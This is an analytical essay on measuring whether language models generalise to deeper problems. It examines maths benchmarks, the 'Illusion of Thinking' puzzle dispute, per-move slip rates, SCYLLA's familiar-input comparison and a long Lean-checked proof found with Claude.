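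Even with known training data, part of the fall may be ordinary difficulty, which a second system trained on the full range of problems can measure. Let $A_{e,h}$ be the accuracy of a system trained only on easy problems and tested on hard ones, and let $f$ stand for training on the full range. Then

$$A_{e,e} - A_{e,h} = (A_{e,e} - A_{f,h}) + (A_{f,h} - A_{e,h})$$

The difference $A_{e,e} - A_{f,h}$ measures the difficulty that remains after suitable training, and $A_{f,h} - A_{e,h}$ measures the accuracy lost to the shift. If accuracy is 98% on easy problems, 88% on hard ones after full training and 60% on hard ones after easy training, then 10 points of the 38-point fall come from difficulty and 28 from the shift, and only those 28 are evidence about generalisation.

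Under a richness shift, misreading the input may be the failure the test is meant to detect. If a system gives one object's colour to another even though each object is legible on its own, it has failed to represent a richer scene. But the test has only measured image resolution if thirty objects are too small to make out. Under a depth shift, misreading only confounds the result, because the test is meant to measure longer reasoning.

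Tools cause the opposite error, since they can keep accuracy high when the system has not learned the procedure. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent networks, which carry a memory of fixed size through a text, learned to evaluate graphs of linked quantities. They could issue a command that lists every place where a pattern occurs in the input. With this tool they solved graphs of 1,000 nodes, larger than those in training. The networks had learned what to look up and how to use it, but the result doesn't show that their own memory would be enough for a larger graph. Testing them on the same task without the tool would show how much their accuracy depends on it.

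### Mathematics problems sorted by difficulty

Samiei and colleagues support their framework with three existing benchmarks. One is GSM8K, the set of school word problems that includes Tina's overtime pay. They sorted its problems by the number of operations in the human-written solution and found that problems with few operations greatly outnumber those with many. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, more steeply for GPT-4o than for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering.

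The other two benchmarks are AIME, an American high-school competition, and Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Their solutions are not divided into standard steps, so Samiei and colleagues counted the tokens in each human solution and put the problems into equal groups of, for example, 150 or 200. Accuracy fell even more steeply than on GSM8K, and the reasoning models again held up better. The researchers take this as support for the view that RL helps models generalise to greater complexity.

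These results show that the models are sensitive to difficulty, but they don't establish a distribution shift, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the longest solutions in the training data are. There is good reason to doubt a shift for GSM8K. The dataset comes with about 7,500 training problems by the same writers, and its problems take two to eight steps, so a model that trained on that training set has already seen eight-step problems. Competition problems and their solutions are also widely available online, so a model may have trained on the hardest items in AIME and Omni-MATH.

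Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while language models scored lower. The 2025 problems were probably not harder, so the most likely explanation is that the models had trained on some of the 2024 problems. If people copy and discuss easy problems more often than hard ones, such exposure can change the slope of an accuracy curve as well as its height.

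A model with a complete procedure would also produce a falling curve if it made occasional errors. If it solves 98% of two-operation problems, its accuracy per operation is about 99%, which implies 92% accuracy on eight-operation problems. A six-point fall is therefore not evidence of a missing procedure. The end of the curve is also unreliable because there are few problems at the top of the range. With 25 problems and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 6 points.

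The comparison between models does not isolate the effect of RL either. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini generate far more text per problem than GPT-4o, and they may have trained on more mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving reasoning and ordinary versions of the same models equal numbers of tokens, spread over several attempts. On MATH-500, an older benchmark, the two versions were about equally likely to solve a problem at least once. The reasoning versions did better on the AIME problems, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the problems were harder or because fewer of them had leaked into the training data.

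Solution length in tokens is a weak proxy for depth. A proof that checks ten separate cases is about ten times as long as a proof that checks one, but it is no deeper. Length also depends on how much working the author writes out, and it doesn't include the search for the idea.

Even the number of operations varies along with other kinds of difficulty. In GSM8K's two-operation example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. Tina's problem has more operations, but it also has more quantities to keep track of and an overtime rule to interpret. People are also more likely to make mistakes when writing long solutions, and if the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

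### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles avoid some of these problems, because one number sets the size of a puzzle and a program can check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The solver can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

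Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this puzzle and three others, with 25 attempts at each size. The reasoning models solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models started to reason less, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

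*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the collapse to the experiment's design, starting with its output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens, but a list for 13 does not. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. He argues that the models chose to stop, and quotes one that stopped to keep its answer from getting too long.

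Stopping early does not explain the errors, because a model that stops early leaves a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues found that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. However, they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook example that the models had probably seen many times, and its length hardly depends on the number of disks. Writing it therefore tests whether a model knows the procedure, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry the procedure out.

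He was right to object that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. In their revised paper, they leave out the impossible cases and point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

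*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. These results make sense because a long solution can be much easier to find than a short one. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry all the others across, a simple routine that takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are far fewer valid routes, and the solver has to search for one.

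Memory load is another possible cause, since a model that writes a long list of moves has to keep track of every disk. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed most of this burden by having the model make one move at a time and then showing it the resulting position, but the collapse came no later. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without breaking any rules.

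A more detailed record of errors helps to separate the causes. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that gives the model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. A bad move is an error in choosing, while a good move followed by a wrong position is an error in updating the state. Without this separation, it can be hard to tell from a single transcript which error occurred. In a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates its own problems, the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then put a disk on top of a smaller one. It continued to move 63 and presented the solution as complete. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six, so the model may have used the wrong solution length as well as the wrong position.

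### How much of the collapse slips can explain

Small error rates per move cause many failures on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles because each added disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 moves. If its chance of making each move correctly were constant, that chance would be $0.182^{1/255}$, or about 99.3%. The table shows the share of puzzles it would solve at other sizes with the same chance per move.

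| Disks | Moves | Accuracy at a constant 99.3% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at nine disks. If its true accuracy were 3%, it would fail all 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. Slips alone could therefore have caused the collapse, but a calculation from one data point is not enough to establish that they did.

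Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that random word choice causes the failures. When they turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1, it collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. But this result doesn't exclude slips, because a model that always picks its most likely move can still pick a wrong one.

The stronger evidence is where the first error occurs. If a model made errors at a constant rate per move, its first error would come at about the same point on average, whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Single runs could easily differ that much by chance, but if the difference holds on average, the larger puzzle made each move less reliable.

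The experiment with the supplied algorithm is informative for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move, but less so for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries each possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the models still had to search.

Tests of newer models have not settled the dispute. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found steep declines. They assume that a model using an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one using rules of thumb would collapse abruptly. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, $p^{2^n-1}$, contradicts this. At 99.9% accuracy per move ($p = 0.999$), a model that follows the algorithm would solve 77% of puzzles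 with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so even a gradual decline would have one.

The best evidence for the role of slips comes from correcting them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides the 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves. For each move, a model answers repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of the others, and the system throws out responses that show signs of trouble. If each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, and all wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right move is

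$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 99\%$ and $k = 4$, the chance of a mistake is about one in 100 million per move, which gives a 99% chance of completing all the moves. The real system completed them without an error, so reliability on single moves was enough to solve a puzzle far larger than those on which accuracy reportedly collapsed. But people had divided up the task, and each model call handled only one move, so the result doesn't show that a model can carry out a million dependent steps unaided.

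### Testing models whose training data are secret

None of these puzzle experiments establishes a depth shift. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models do badly at River Crossing because large examples are rare online. They add that accuracy may depend more on the solutions a model has learned than on a puzzle's computational complexity. If so, the puzzle size at which a model's accuracy collapses depends partly on its training data.

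When a model's training data is secret, researchers can use inputs the model generates to estimate what is familiar to it. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* with SCYLLA, a benchmark of 20 tasks that mostly use lists of numbers. The tasks span five levels of difficulty, from finding the largest number to finding a subset with a given sum. For each task, they had the model write at least 10,000 example inputs, which mostly contained numbers below 100, in lists of 4 to 16. These examples served as the familiar test. The unfamiliar test used lists of the same lengths, but with numbers up to 9,999 that the model had not produced.

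They then compared accuracy on familiar inputs, $A_{ID}$, with accuracy on unfamiliar ones, $A_{OOD}$, and gave each model a score:

$$S = A_{OOD} - \max(0, A_{ID} - A_{OOD})$$

A model with 60% accuracy on both tests scores 0.6, while one with 80% on familiar inputs and 60% on unfamiliar ones scores 0.4. Of the 28 models, o1-mini did best, scoring 1 on the easiest level and 0.68 on the hardest. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.997 to 0.24. For many models, the accuracy gap between the tests was small on easy tasks, widened on harder ones and narrowed again on the hardest. Larger models tended to reach their widest gap at a harder level. Qi and colleagues interpret the widest gap as the point where a model relies most on memorisation.

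The same pattern would appear if unfamiliar numbers lowered the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. If that amount were 1.5, an accuracy of 99% would fall to 96%, 70% to 34%, and 5% to 1%. The gap is widest in the middle because a fixed change in log-odds changes accuracy less near 0% and 100%. The widest gap may therefore mark the level at which a model succeeds about half the time, rather than a change in how it solves problems.

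The unfamiliar numbers are also larger. Adding four-digit numbers takes more digit operations than adding two-digit numbers, so part of the accuracy gap could come from the longer arithmetic. Unfamiliar two-digit numbers would be a better control, but the models had probably already produced most two-digit numbers.

SCYLLA keeps the lists at the same length as the tasks get harder, which many benchmarks fail to do. However, its levels are based on the running time of the algorithms, which measures total work rather than depth. For example, a list of 16 numbers contains 560 sets of three and 1,820 sets of four, but a solver can check all the sets at the same time. The comparison of inputs holds the task fixed and changes only the numbers, so it tests whether a skill depends on familiar material. That is useful to know, but the change in numbers is neither a richness shift nor a depth shift.

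A model can't recall the answers to freshly generated problems, such as those in *BeyondBench*, but it may have practised on others of the same kind and depth, because anyone with a generator can produce millions of them for training. Invented operations are a better safeguard against such practice. Yuan and colleagues gave their string functions meaningless names, so they knew how many functions each training problem combined, although their model could still have learned about combining functions in general from earlier training.

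A very large problem can also make a distribution shift very likely. Writing out a 20-disk solution would take about ten million tokens, and few if any training documents contain such a list. But no model could write that list in a single answer, so the output limit could again explain a failure. Splitting the task into short answers avoids the limit, but then none of the answers is longer than those in training.

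### Whether more data could be enough

Samiei and colleagues conclude that generalisation to greater complexity is "not a matter of scale but of architecture", on the grounds that someone can always construct a problem harder than everything in the training set. Their own formula casts doubt on this premise, since it puts a ceiling on complexity for any task that one program can solve. Even if the premise holds, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system might still learn to solve the harder problem from those in the training set.

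More data can help by ruling out wrong rules. Adding problems with one, three and five steps to Zhao and colleagues' two-step training set would have ruled out the rule "write two steps", but not "apply every transformation, up to five". No finite training set can rule out every rule with a limit like this, so Samiei and colleagues are right that a system needs a built-in preference for rules without an arbitrary limit.

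Training can produce that preference without a new architecture. With the same architecture, Yuan and colleagues' network solved far more three-function problems after RL than after imitating correct solutions. SCYLLA gives weaker evidence for this. On its middle level, three generations of Qwen models with about seven billion parameters scored 0.15, 0.07 and 0.51. All three are transformers, so the jump in the last generation probably came mostly from training, although it may also reflect practice on similar tasks.

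Samiei and colleagues propose three built-in preferences: for modular solutions, for computation that grows with the problem, and for an external memory. Chain of thought already lets computation grow. The recurrent networks with a search tool support the case for external memory, but their memory was outside the network, and they learned to use it from examples. In their abstract, Samiei and colleagues ask for new "architectures and training regimes", which fits the evidence better than their conclusion does.

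They also compare language models with people, and say that people can multiply numbers of any length given enough attention and working memory. This condition rules out slips and memory limits for people but not for models. Someone multiplying two 50-digit numbers on paper would probably make a mistake too, but we would not normally infer that they had never learned to multiply.

To test the claim about data directly, researchers could train several architectures on problems with at most ten dependent steps, increase the number and variety of examples, and measure accuracy at 20 and 40 steps. If one architecture stopped improving well below the accuracy that its slip rate allows while another kept improving, that would be evidence that architecture matters. If they all kept improving, that would be evidence against the claim.

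### Long computer-checked proofs

A recent proof makes it hard to argue that current AI systems collapse after a few hundred steps. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested failed at a puzzle with 255 moves, so a system that helps to produce a valid argument of this length has clearly overcome some of the obstacles that stopped them.

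The proof still doesn't measure a depth shift. Anthropic has not published Claude's training data, so we can't compare the proof's depth with the maximum in training. The certification covers only the statement and the proof, not how Alpöge and Claude found it, how many attempts failed, or who contributed which steps. A single success also doesn't show how accuracy changes with depth.

The number of lines is an even worse measure of depth than the length of a competition solution. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original files and then a shortened version of about 76,000 lines. The original is more than 200 times as long, though both prove the same theorem. Many lemmas in a proof do not depend on one another. The proof also builds on Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics, so a long chain of earlier results can count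 as a single step.

Lean also changes the task. If Claude can run the checker while it works, it can find a faulty step and try again, so errors don't accumulate as they do in an unchecked list of moves. This is a sensible way to do mathematics, but success then depends on both the model and the checker.

Lean proofs could still support a proper test, because the files record which other results each result uses. Rubinstein's independent check covered 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend, and a program could find the longest chain of dependencies among them. Researchers could train a prover only on proofs with short chains and test it on theorems whose known proofs all have long ones. They would have to look for proofs with shorter chains, because a known proof gives only an upper limit on a theorem's depth.
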